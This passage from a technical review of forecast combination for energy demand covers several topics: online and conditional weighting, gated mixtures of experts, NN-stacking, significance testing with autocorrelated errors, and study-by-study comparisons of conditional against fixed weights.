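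Recent errors are essential when a change, such as a lockdown, isn't in the calendar. But they can mislead forecasters who read too much into a few days. During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their method by hand. On one Monday they used a single model because it had been their best that week and seemed especially good on Mondays. On one Sunday they brought back a method that had done well on Sundays. Together, their changes, only some of which involved the day of the week, raised their MAE from 10.51 to 10.84 MW.

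None of these studies tests error-driven and conditional weights on the same component forecasts. The French comparison by de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, which a later section covers, does include online aggregation.

### Late and revised outcomes

Demand figures can also change after publication. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, using the day-ahead forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones. They combined each published forecast with two corrected versions. One correction stayed fixed after training, and the other kept learning from new errors.

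The weights depend only on past losses, through the exponential update at the start of this section. Neither the weights nor the corrections use the calendar or the weather directly, although the operators' forecasts may already use them. Each update happens only once the whole 24-hour forecast can be scored, and the starting weights come from running the update on earlier data.

The provisional demand figures came out within about an hour and the settled ones up to three months later. The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the operator's forecast, in data ending in January 2019. In the last column, the settled figures arrived 30 days late.

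| Zone | Average revision | Learn and score on provisional | Learn on provisional, score on settled | Learn and score on settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57.3% | −53.2% | −46.9% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −2.4% | −0.1% | −9.2% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.3% | −0.6% | −15.7% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% | −6.5% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11.2% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −25.0% | −43.7% |
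| Italy | 9.4% | −10.1% | +6.2% | −50.2% |

Updating the weights with provisional figures made the forecasts less accurate against the settled figures in three zones, most of all in Italy, where the revisions were largest. A revision shifts the errors of all three component forecasts in the same direction, and weights that sum to one can't remove a shared error.

The large gains come mainly from the corrections. In Germany, the fixed correction alone lowered the error on provisional figures by 25.1%, about as much as the combination did. The weights were most useful where a correction failed. In Denmark, where the operator's forecast was already very accurate, the learning correction alone raised the error by 85%, but the combination was still slightly more accurate than the operator's. Equal weights improved the forecast in only four of the seven zones.

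Adding the average of recent errors to the operator's forecast reduced the error by 18.1% on average, compared with 13.7% for the combination, but raised it by 23% in Denmark. When Kim and colleagues added this correction to the combination as a fourth component, the mean reduction grew to 20.9%, but the error in Denmark was still 5% higher than with no correction. The starting weights had favoured the new component, and the first outcomes arrived too late to prevent this increase.

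Faster adaptation can also worsen performance when outcomes arrive late. Kim and colleagues replayed the tests with Bernstein aggregation, which did as well as the ordinary exponential update on provisional figures. It did worse with settled figures that arrived 30 days late, because it concentrated its weights based on evidence that was already out of date.

They also checked how much the exact weights mattered by comparing the weights on the two corrections with the best weights in hindsight. The comparison used 415 runs from the whole study, which covered other kinds of data as well as demand. In the most extreme run, the weight used and the best weight differed by a factor of 30, but their losses differed by only 0.09%. The errors of the two corrections had a correlation of 0.968, so it hardly mattered which one got the weight. In half of all the runs, the weight was more than 0.2 away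 from the best one, which added a median of 1.2% to the combination's error variance.

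## What does a neural network add when it sets the weights?

The additive scores described earlier can treat Monday mornings differently from other mornings only if the forecaster adds a term for them. A neural network can learn such a term from the data. In a common design, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Suppose $M$ is one on Mondays and $H$ is one in the early morning, and both are otherwise zero. A unit that calculates $\max(0, M + H - 1)$ then outputs one on Monday mornings and zero at all other times. If this output adds 2 to model B's score and the two models' scores are otherwise equal, B's weight is 0.88 on Monday mornings and 0.5 the rest of the week. Training sets the numbers inside the unit, so the forecaster doesn't need to know beforehand that Monday mornings matter.

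A network that sets the weights is called a gate. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) combined a gate with several component networks, a system now known as a mixture of experts. The gate uses side information to produce a score for each component, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. In their system the gate typically gets the same inputs as the components, but a demand forecaster could give it only the calendar and the weather.

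### Training the gate alone or with the components

A forecaster can train the gate on finished forecasts, as in stacking, which leaves the component models unchanged. The forecaster can also train the gate and the components together, in which case the choice of error measure affects what the components learn.

Suppose demand is 52,000 MW, model A forecasts 51,000 MW and model B forecasts 54,000 MW. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 52,500 MW. This is too high, so training to minimize the squared error of the combination lowers both forecasts, even though A's is already too low. The models learn to cancel each other's errors, and neither has to forecast well by itself.

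Jacobs and colleagues wanted each network to handle its own kind of case, so they compared every component with the outcome separately. For a single number, their error measure is

$$-\log \sum_k w_k(z)\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(y - f_k)^2} .$$

Training then moves each component towards the outcome by an amount proportional to its error times its share of the sum,

$$h_k = \frac{w_k\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(y - f_k)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(y - f_j)^2}} .$$

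In units of 1,000 MW, the errors in the example are 1 and 2, so A's share is 0.82 and B's is 0.18. A moves up by an amount proportional to 0.82, and B moves down by an amount proportional to 0.36. Training also moves the gate's weights towards these shares, so A gets more weight the next time similar conditions occur, learns more from them, and increases its share further. Two networks that start almost the same can end up specialising in different conditions.

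The same feedback can leave components unused. A component with almost no weight has almost no share, so training hardly changes it and it can't catch up. Jacobs and colleagues tested mixtures of four and eight networks on telling four vowels apart, and in every run all but two or three networks ended with a weight of practically zero. The mixtures got 90% of the test cases right, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed only about half as many passes through the training data.

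Later designs try to keep all the components in use. Yemets, Lukashchuk and Izonin (2025), in *GateTS*, note that mixtures of experts are harder to use in practice because they usually need careful tuning and an extra loss to balance the load between components. *Mixture of Experts with Entropic Regularization for Data Classification* adds a reward for spreading the weights. El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Fast Training of Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Forecasting via Expert Loss Integration*, include the components' own losses in training, which should train even a component with no weight.

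None of this arises with finished forecasts, where a component that the gate gives no weight is just redundant. Joint training also has the problem that stacking was designed to avoid, because the gate is trained on how well the components fit their own training data. An operator who buys forecasts and can't retrain the models behind them can't use joint training.

### Gated experts for French demand

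Weigend, Mangeas and Srivastava (1995), in *Nonlinear gated experts for time series*, trained a gate and several networks together and let each network have its own typical error, $\sigma_k$. A component's share of a case becomes

$$h_k \propto \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\, e^{-(y-f_k)^2/2\sigma_k^2} .$$

Suppose one network has a typical error of 500 MW and another of 2,000 MW, and the gate gives them equal weight. If both miss by 500 MW, training assigns 71% of the case to the first network. If both miss by 2,000 MW, the first network's share is 0.2%. Unpredictable days therefore go to the second network, and fitting them doesn't distort the first network's forecasts of ordinary days.

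*Time series analysis and prediction using gated experts* describes tests of the method on an artificial series that switched at random between two processes, on the light intensity of a laser, and on daily electricity demand in France. It reports that the gate correctly discovered the regimes, and that the separate error widths were important for finding them. The gated experts also overfitted less than single networks, because each expert could match its error width to the noise in its regime.

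Only the artificial series has known regimes to check the gate against. The comparison with single networks also can't show how much the gate contributed, because averaging several networks with fixed weights often reduces overfitting too.

The regimes may not be stable either. Bron and Zijlstra (1998), in *The Gated Experts Network and Time Series Prediction*, rebuilt the method and found that the gate didn't always divide the conditions as one might expect, and that the division depended on the starting values of the gate and the components. An operator who wants to identify regimes from a gate should therefore train it several times and check whether the same ones reappear.

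### NN-stacking

Coscrato, Inácio and Izbicki (2019), in *The NN-Stacking*, used a neural network to combine finished forecasts, so their method is the neural counterpart of covariate-dependent stacking. The network computes the weights from the side information and is trained to minimize the squared error of the combined out-of-sample forecasts. In the unconstrained version, the weights can be any numbers.

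In the constrained version, the network instead produces a matrix $M^{-1}(z)$, the inverse of the components' expected squared errors and cross-products in condition $z$. The weights are

$$w(z) = \frac{M^{-1}(z)\,\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top} M^{-1}(z)\,\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For unbiased forecasts, these are the minimum-variance weights of Bates and Granger, recalculated for each condition. Coscrato and colleagues present them as non-negative, but the formula only makes them sum to one, so highly correlated errors can still produce a negative weight.

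Their first test used 241,600 measurements of program performance on graphics processors. The six component models were three linear regressions, two tree-based models and a gradient boosting model.

| Method | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Fitting time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stacking weights | 30,829 | 62.4 | 63 |
| Neural weights that sum to one | 18,749 | 51.7 | 3,387 |
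| Unconstrained neural weights | 11,336 | 45.9 | 3,540 |
| One neural network, no components | 14,596 | 52.3 | 380 |

Letting the weights vary lowered the mean squared error by 39% with the constraint and by 63% without it. But the single network in the last row, which predicted the outcome directly from the same inputs, had a lower mean squared error than the constrained combination and took about a ninth of the time to fit.

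It also suggests why the unconstrained version did so well. A network that can set the weights to any value can turn a component forecast into any other number, so it can act as a forecasting model itself. Many of the fitted weights were below zero or above one. Part of the 63% therefore probably comes from adding a flexible new model rather than from choosing well among the old ones, much as Zhou and Lin found for covariate-dependent stacking.

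Coscrato and colleagues found the largest gains on big data sets. They also found that including near-duplicate models did not improve the results. The three linear models had almost perfectly correlated errors, and dropping two of these models left the results unchanged.

### A gate that weights inputs instead of forecasts

Some recent demand models use a gate for a different purpose. In *External Data-Enhanced Meta-Representation for Adaptive Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2025), the gate chooses among external inputs such as weather, calendar and price. *From Shared Demand Patterns to Local Uncertainty* (Li, Cheng and Weng, 2026) builds on that model.

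1. A small network converts each external input into a vector $\psi_j$.
2. The gate calculates a score for each input from the recent history of demand, keeps the highest few, and turns them into weights $l_j$ with a softmax.
3. The model adds up the weighted vectors and a learned constant, $\phi = \phi_0 + \sum_j l_j \psi_j$.
4. It multiplies the demand reading by $\phi$ and passes the result to a recurrent network, which produces the forecast distribution.

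If the scores for weather, calendar and price are 2, 1 and −1 and the gate keeps two of them, weather gets a weight of 0.73, the calendar 0.27 and price zero. The model applies these weights before it has made a forecast, and it only ever makes one, so it has no forecasts to average and the 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of the forecast comes from a weather-based model. Conditional weights depend on the weather and the calendar, but here the weights depend on past demand and the model applies them to the weather and the calendar.

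Li and colleagues argue that the constant $\phi_0$ lets the model rely on demand history alone when the external inputs are uninformative. But the softmax weights always sum to one, so the gate can't switch off all the inputs. The model can ignore them only if the weighted vectors are zero or cancel out.

The test covered day-ahead forecasts for 590 simulated customers in December 2018, after training on January to October. The model with the input gate had an RMSE of 4.87 kW and a CRPS of 1.32 kW, while an ordinary recurrent network (an LSTM) had 4.90 kW and 1.31 kW. Adding adjustments for different types of customer lowered the errors to 4.50 kW and 1.18 kW. The test didn't include a version of the model without the gate, so it can't show what the gate contributes, and it didn't evaluate combining forecasts.

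### A bounded weather factor for solar power

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Power Forecasting*, did weight finished forecasts, and they compared the result with fixed weights. They forecast solar output up to four hours ahead. They first estimated fixed weights $w_k$ for each site and horizon, then multiplied them by a factor that depends on whether the weather is clear, mixed or adverse:

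$$w_k(z) = \frac{w_k\, e^{\delta_k(z)}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\delta_j(z)}}, \qquad \delta_k(z) = u_k(z) - \bar u(z), \qquad u_k(z) = 0.75\,\tanh b_k(z).$$

Training determines only the coefficients $b_k(z)$. The value of $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so $u_k$ stays between −0.75 and 0.75. Subtracting the average, $\bar u$, doesn't affect the weights. Models of the same family can share a coefficient, which makes their weights rise and fall together.

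With two families, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of $e^{u_1 - u_2}$. The exponent can't exceed 1.5, so the factor is at most 4.5:

| Fixed weight on family 1 | Lowest possible weight | Highest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

A family that is nearly useless on average therefore can't dominate the forecast in any weather. If every $b_k$ is zero, every factor is $e^0 = 1$, and the weights equal the fixed ones. Sun and colleagues also penalize the squared $\delta_k$, which pulls the weights towards the fixed ones, as in the shrinkage described earlier.

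They used the gate only if it lowered the mean absolute error in each of three consecutive blocks of later data. Otherwise they kept the fixed weights.

They ran the test three times, with different random starts, on each of four public data sets. Each run combined nine neural networks and five simpler models. The gate failed all three runs on data from the GEFCom2014 forecasting competition and passed one of the nine runs on the other data sets. If a worthless gate had an even chance on each block, it would pass one run in eight, so one pass in 12 runs is no evidence that the gate works.

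The table gives mean absolute errors on the test data. They are percentages of capacity for GEFCom2014 and of the highest output in the training data for the rest. The gate column shows the gate's results whether or not it passed.

| Data | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Weather gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2014 | 6.983 | 6.203 | 6.202 |
| Las Vegas | 5.002 | 4.025 | 4.014 |
| German households | 6.605 | 5.655 | 5.662 |
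| Australian households | 7.600 | 6.677 | 6.672 |

Estimating fixed weights lowered the error by 11% to 20% compared with equal weights, which did badly because some of the component forecasts were very crude. The gate then changed the error by −0.3% to +0.1%, and none of its improvements was statistically significant. The gate had lowered the error by 0.06% on the private system its developers built it for, in a test period they had already inspected several times.

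The last three data sets should have favoured the gate, since it used a reconstruction of the actual weather instead of a forecast. However, most of the component models received the same weather data, so using it again to set the weights may have added little. The GEFCom2014 confirmation was also a hard test, because Sun and colleagues fitted the weights on July to September and checked the gate in December.

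### The price in data and transparency

A neural gate can capture interactions that nobody specified, but it needs a lot of data to distinguish them from noise. In the processor test, a gate with three hidden layers of 100 units has about 22,000 coefficients. Stopping the training early limits how flexibly the gate can fit the data, but Coscrato and colleagues still had about 181,000 observations for fitting. Ten years of half-hourly demand would supply nearly as many, but if the errors were as persistent as in the earlier hourly example, those observations would carry only as much information as about 4,400 independent ones.

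Even for the small solar gate, the error from estimating extra weights was large relative to the possible gain. With 14 components and three kinds of weather, the gate has 26 more free weights at each horizon than the fixed combination. By the earlier formula, estimating them without a penalty from the 6,072 forecasts in the final GEFCom2014 fit would add 0.4% to the mean squared error. The actual increase would be larger because those forecasts overlap, although the bound and the penalty reduce it.

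An operator can always see the weights a neural gate assigns for a given evening, but can't easily tell why it assigns them. Additive stacking is easier to interpret because it has a separate curve for each variable. Accumulated local effects can produce similar curves for a neural gate, but they average over the interactions that the network was meant to capture. For example, an effect specific to Monday mornings would largely be averaged out in the curve for hour of day.

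A bound would make a neural gate less risky in conditions it hasn't seen. The network could calculate the $b_k$ in the solar formula from the hour, the weekday and the temperature. At 45 °C its output might be meaningless, but with two component forecasts and fixed weights of 0.5, neither weight could go above 0.82.

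## Do conditional weights improve demand forecasts in fair comparisons?

A fair test applies conditional, fixed and equal weights to the same component forecasts, so that only the weights differ. The forecaster fits the weights and makes every other choice about them using only data from before the test period. The test should cover at least a full year, because weights that improve forecasts in January may worsen them in July. Fay and Ringwood's Irish study covered only January to March, and the post-COVID competition lasted 30 days.

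A combination usually has more data than a single model, because the forecaster fits its weights on recent months that the component models never saw. Sun and colleagues removed this advantage in their solar tests by refitting a gradient boosting model on those months too, with the same weather inputs. The fixed-weight combination then had errors 1.1%, 4.4% and 1.6% lower than the boosting model on three data sets. Its errors were 6.2% lower on GEFCom2014, where the boosting model had neither the extra months nor the full weather history. The data sets differ, so the missing information may explain only part of the larger difference.

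### A significance test for correlated errors

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. It works on the difference in loss between two forecasts, $d_t = L(e_{A,t}) - L(e_{B,t})$, where the loss can be the squared error, the absolute error or another measure. The statistic is the average difference divided by an estimate of its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat\gamma_j\Big)}} .$$

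Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance of $d_t$ with its value $j$ periods earlier. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. This test is only for the average difference, unlike the Giacomini and White test described earlier, which is for differences that depend on conditions.

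The sum in the denominator accounts for autocorrelation. Suppose a year of hourly results gives a statistic of 5 without that sum. If the loss differences have an hour-to-hour correlation of 0.90, as in the earlier example, the correct value is about 1.1. Even ideal forecasts made 24 hours ahead can have errors that are correlated up to 23 hours apart, so $m$ should be at least 23. Long spells of unusual weather can require a larger $m$.

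Another approach is to resample whole blocks of time. ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, did this 5,000 times with one-week blocks and again with two-week blocks, and counted a win as clear only if both versions agreed. Each full test window had 840 hourly forecast starting points but only about five independent weeks.

### Weak baselines and many variants

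ChandraMohan's study shows how much the baseline can affect a measured gain, though it isn't about combination weights. It compared the same electricity demand forecasts from Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained model, with different simple rules. A week ahead, the model clearly beat a repeat of last week's demand in 21 of 30 cases, with a median gain of 17.3%. Against a rule chosen on earlier data, it clearly won in 14 cases, with a median gain of 11.9%. In one zone of Tetouan, Morocco, changing the baseline reduced the gain from 41.0% to 10.5%.

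One candidate rule was the simplest form of conditional combination. It repeated last week's value on Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays, and yesterday's value on other days. Another blended the two values with a fixed weight. But ChandraMohan reports errors only for the rule selected in each case, so the results don't show whether the weekday rule beat the fixed blend.

Studies of combinations can mislead in the same way. In *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) combined 13 models of New England demand using fixed weights for each quantile. Averaged over nine series, the pinball loss was about 4% lower than with the best single model, but only about 2% lower than with equal weights. About half of the apparent benefit of estimating the weights therefore came from averaging. If researchers compare conditional weights only with single models, they will also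 attribute the benefit of averaging to the weather or the calendar.

A simple baseline can make the whole combination look better than it is. *FACTS-MAS* forecast the number of homes for sale four weeks ahead with an error of 2.1%, half the 4.2% error from repeating the latest value. But a single exponential smoothing model did about as well.

Trying many versions of a method and reporting the best one also exaggerates its accuracy. Suppose ten versions of conditional weights are all exactly as good as fixed weights, and chance typically moves the measured gain of each by 1% in either direction. If those chance effects are independent, the best of the ten will seem 1.5% better than fixed weights on average. Versions of one method tend to resemble each other, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Choosing the version before the test does. FACTS-MAS fixed its settings, hypotheses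 and significance tests before opening its last 29 weeks of data.

### French national demand

The study by de Vilmarest and colleagues comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its demand model lets the effects of the calendar and the weather drift over time, as in the winning entry to the post-COVID competition. An algorithm called Viking estimates the drift and adjusts its speed. De Vilmarest and colleagues ran this model separately on three weather forecasts: Arpège from MétéoFrance, and HRES and EPS from ECMWF.

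They then combined the three demand forecasts in four ways. Equal weights needed no estimation, and the fixed weights came from 2021 and 2022. Online aggregation used the Bernstein method with squared error. Additive stacking made the weights smooth functions of MétéoFrance's temperature forecast, so an operator could have calculated them in advance. The RMSE of forecasts made 24 hours ahead, in MW, was:

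| Forecast | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Arpège weather | 1,117 | 1,004 |
| HRES weather | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| EPS weather | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Equal weights | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights | 1,085 | 961 |
| Online aggregation | 1,090 | 958 |
| Temperature-dependent weights | 1,082 | 960 |

The temperature-dependent weights beat the fixed ones by 3 MW (0.3%) in 2023 and by 1 MW (0.1%) in 2024. They had the lowest error in 2023 but did slightly worse than equal weights in 2024. De Vilmarest and colleagues concluded that a simple average already gave most of the benefit, and chose fixed weights because these were slightly better than equal weights and hardly more complicated.

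The best weights seemed to depend on temperature, but the gain was small because the three demand forecasts were too similar for the weights to matter much. We can calculate how similar they were from the published errors, because the mean squared error of a simple average equals the average mean squared error of its components minus their average squared distance from it. In 2024 the simple average had a mean squared error of 0.916 million MW² and its components averaged 1.052 million MW², so their average squared distance from it was about 0.137 million MW². Any two of the forecasts therefore typically differed by about 640 MW. In 2023 they differed by about 660 MW, and their errors had a correlation of roughly 0.8 in both years.

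Suppose two forecasts typically differ by 650 MW, and the best weight on one of them is 0.1 above the fixed weight half of the time and 0.1 below it the other half. By the earlier formula for the gain from conditional weights, using the best weights would lower the mean squared error by 4,225 MW², which would reduce an RMSE of 1,025 MW by only about 2 MW. A swing of 0.2 either way would reduce it by about 8 MW. To lower the RMSE by 5%, the weight would have to swing by 0.49 either way, which would move nearly all the weight from one forecast to the other.

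The forecasts were similar because they came from the same demand model and differed only in their weather input. They largely shared the model's own errors, which no weights could correct. The model also adapted separately to each weather forecast, so it had probably already corrected some of the temperature-related bias that the weights could otherwise have exploited.

The study doesn't report a significance test, but one probably wouldn't have shown whether the gain is real. If the true gain is 2 MW and the errors are as persistent as in the earlier hourly example, the expected Diebold–Mariano statistic after two years is only about 1. We would need about 17 years of hourly data for an 80% chance of a significant result. So we can't rule out a real improvement, but it would be too small to matter much to an operator.

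The study also provides little evidence on calendar-based weights, because its weights depended only on temperature. Adding the calendar would probably have helped little, since the three component models don't differ in how they treat weekdays and holidays. A better test would combine models that do differ in this way.

### Italian demand by quarter-hour

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2025), in *Energy load forecasting using Terna public data*, combined two very different forecasts of Italian demand. One was the forecast from Terna, the grid operator, and the other was simply demand at the same time on the previous day. They estimated the weights from the previous four weeks, updated them every day and tested them on every quarter-hour of 2024, for the whole country and for seven zones. Their mean absolute errors, relative to Terna's, were:

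| Forecast | Italy | Average of the zones |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day's demand | 4.67 | 4.27 |
| Equal weights | 2.54 | 2.29 |
| Weights based on error variances | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Weights that also use the covariance | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| All zones combined jointly | 0.929 | 0.937 |

Equal weights are too weak a baseline here because one component's errors are nearly five times as large as the other's. Weights based on error variances give the less accurate component only about 4% of the total. A study that compared a method only with equal weights could have reported an error reduction of about 60% even if the method did no better than Terna's own forecast.

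The 7.1% gain in the last row comes from combining forecasts across zones, not from conditional weighting. Each zone's forecast also uses both forecasts for the other zones, and the national forecast is the sum of the zone forecasts.

The paper's formulas apply to one quarter-hour at a time, but it doesn't state whether each quarter-hour had its own weights. If each did, those weights brought no improvement nationally when the zones weren't combined. If not, the study didn't test weights that depend on the time of day. Either way, the paper doesn't compare separate weights for each quarter-hour with one set for the whole day.

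Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also ran Diebold–Mariano tests for each of the 96 quarter-hours. The joint method was significantly better than Terna's forecast in 72% of them, although the text describes the improvement as significant throughout the day. The variance-based weights were significantly better than Terna's forecast in 42% of the quarter-hours and significantly worse in 36%. So the previous day's demand seems to improve the forecast at some times of day and worsen it at others. This is a reason to try weights that depend on the time of day, provided that earlier data determine which times get more weight.

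The day of the week is an even more obvious candidate. The previous day's demand predicts demand poorly on Saturdays and Mondays, but much better from Tuesday to Friday. Weights estimated from four whole weeks average over both cases. Adding one weight for Tuesday to Friday and another for the remaining days would be a simple and fair test of calendar-dependent weights.

### Similar cases in 35 countries

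*Stacking for Probabilistic Short-term Load Forecasting* (Dudek, 2024) tested whether a combination does better when it learns only from similar past hours. It combined 16 models' forecasts of hourly demand in each of 35 European countries to predict the 1% to 99% quantiles. It compared learning from all hours since the start of 2018 with learning from only the 20 to 300 past hours when the 16 forecasts had been most similar to the current ones.

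Learning from all the data gave a lower quantile error than learning only from similar cases. Accuracy improved as the number of similar cases grew, and the linear version had especially large errors with few cases. This is a clear null result, but it bears only indirectly on side information, because the method judged similarity by the component forecasts instead of the date or the weather. Two hours with similar demand can fall in different seasons, when different models do well. The test also used only 100 hours per country, all from the second half of 2018.

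### Gas and retail demand

The most favourable figures come from Fazla, Aydin and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Ensemble Learning for Time Series*. They combined a linear seasonal model and a model based on decision trees, with weights that depended on the same variables as the component models. They tested these weights on the last 300 days of a 1,000-day record of household gas demand in Turkey, and on 100 days of sales in one department of a Walmart store. Their total squared errors, with the best single model set to 100, were:

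| Forecast | Gas | Retail sales |
|---|---|---|
| Linear seasonal model | 175 | 133 |
| Tree-based model | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed regression weights | 125 | 117 |
| Conditional weights from trees, non-negative and summing to one | 86 | 96 |
| Conditional weights from trees, summing to one | 96 | 96 |
| Conditional weights from a neural network, non-negative and summing to one | 99 | 98 |
| Conditional weights from a neural network, summing to one | 90 | 97 |
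| Conditional weights from a neural network, unconstrained | 123 | – |

The best conditional weights lowered the squared error for gas demand by 32% compared with fixed regression weights. But those fixed weights are a weak baseline, because they did much worse than the tree-based model alone. Much of the difference also comes from the constraints. Without them, the neural network's conditional weights were less than 2% better than the fixed weights.

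A fairer baseline would be fixed weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Fazla and colleagues report results for neither this baseline nor equal weights, but we calculate that some such fixed weights would have matched their best result if the errors of the two gas models had a correlation of about 0.37 or less. At higher correlations, the conditional weights did better than any such fixed weights could have.

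The retail improvement is much smaller. Over only 100 days, the squared error of the best conditional weights was 4% lower than that of the tree-based model. The best version also differed between the two series, so it is risky to report whichever did best on the test data.

Italian gas demand offers a clearer reason to let the weights change with the season. In *Ensembling methods for countrywide short term forecasting of gas demand*, Marziali, Fabbiani and De Nicolao (2019) cite an earlier finding that the best model of household demand was a neural network in winter and a Gaussian process in summer, but they used the same weights all year. In their test on total gas demand from 2015 to 2018, the mean absolute error was 5.42 million cubic metres a day for the best single model, 5.61 for equal weights and 5.29 for estimated fixed weights.

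The plain average of a subset of the nine models had the lowest error, 5.13. Marziali and colleagues chose the subset for each test year by trying 501 subsets on the year before. This can leave out poor models, such as a nearest-neighbour method whose error was 9.54, and it would be a hard baseline for seasonal weights to beat. The researchers estimated the weights from a single year of daily data. By the earlier formula, separate winter and summer weights for nine models would then add about 2.2% to the mean squared error, even if the days were independent.

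### The demand studies side by side

The table includes studies that put weights on finished forecasts. The last column gives the improvement over the baseline next to it.

| Study | Target | Component forecasts | Side information | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vilmarest and colleagues | French electricity | One model with three weather forecasts | Forecast temperature | Fixed weights | RMSE 0.3% lower in 2023, 0.1% in 2024 |
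| Girolimetto and Di Fonzo | Italian electricity | Operator's forecast, previous day's demand | Possibly the quarter-hour | Operator's forecast | None nationally without combining zones |
| Dudek | Electricity, 35 countries | 16 models | Similar component forecasts | Same method fitted to all data | None; less accurate |
| Fay and Ringwood | Irish electricity | Four neural networks | Hour | Best single network | MAPE 2.15% instead of 2.27% |
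| Ziel | Electricity, undisclosed place | Five models | Hour | Best single model | MAE about 4% lower |
| De Vilmarest and Goude | Electricity, same place | 28 versions of four models | Hour | Adapted regression | MAE 3% lower |
| Taylor and Majithia | British electricity | Past demand curves | Weather and other criteria | Unclear | Encouraging; size unclear |
| Capezza and colleagues | Irish households | Four models | Time, weekday, absence | Single models | Not measured against fixed weights |
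| V'yugin and Trunov | Electricity in one zone | 32 specialised regressions, plus more general models | Hour, day type, season | Random forest | Lower MAE; no figure |
| Fazla and colleagues | Turkish household gas | Two models | Inputs of the component models | Fixed regression weights | Squared error 32% lower |
| Fazla and colleagues | Store sales | Two models | Inputs of the component models | Fixed regression weights | Squared error 18% lower |
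| Oelrich and colleagues | Bike rentals | Three models | Weather, family holidays | Fixed optimised weights | Total log score 15 higher over 330 days |

Only the French, gas, retail and bike studies compare fixed weights with conditional weights that use outside information. The gas and retail tests use a poor fixed baseline, and the bike study gave its weights holiday information that the component models lacked. The French result is therefore the most reliable, although its component models were similar, which left little room for improvement.

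### Do larger differences between forecasts bring larger gains?

For a given change in the best weight, the possible gain from conditional weights is proportional to the squared difference between the forecasts. The figures in *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load* show how much larger that difference can be when different organisations build the forecasts. In 2019, one of the paper's new models had a mean squared error of 0.98 GW² and Terna's forecast had 1.43 GW². The covariance of their errors was only 0.29 GW², so a simple average of the two should have had a mean squared error of about 0.75 GW².

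The mean squared difference between these two forecasts was therefore about 1.8 GW², more than twice the mean squared error of their average. In the French study, it was about 0.4 times that error. If the best weight varied by 0.1 either way, following it would lower the mean squared error by about 2.4% for the Italian pair, compared with 0.4% in France. The Italian study didn't test conditional weights, so we don't know whether the best weight changed at all.

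Differences between forecasts help much less when they exist mainly because one forecast is bad. Among the zones Girolimetto and Di Fonzo tested, the variance-based weights lowered the error most, by 4.4%, in Sardinia, where the previous day's demand was most accurate relative to Terna's forecast. In the North, where it was nearly six times as inaccurate, the weights didn't lower the error. These weights weren't designed to respond to the weather or the calendar, but condition-dependent weights would have the same problem if one forecast were much worse in every condition.

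Even a varied set of reasonable models may not be enough for conditional weights to help. In the solar study, Sun and colleagues found that removing either the neural networks or the simpler models made the combined forecast worse on all three data sets where they tried it. The models complemented each other, yet the weather gate brought no significant gain.
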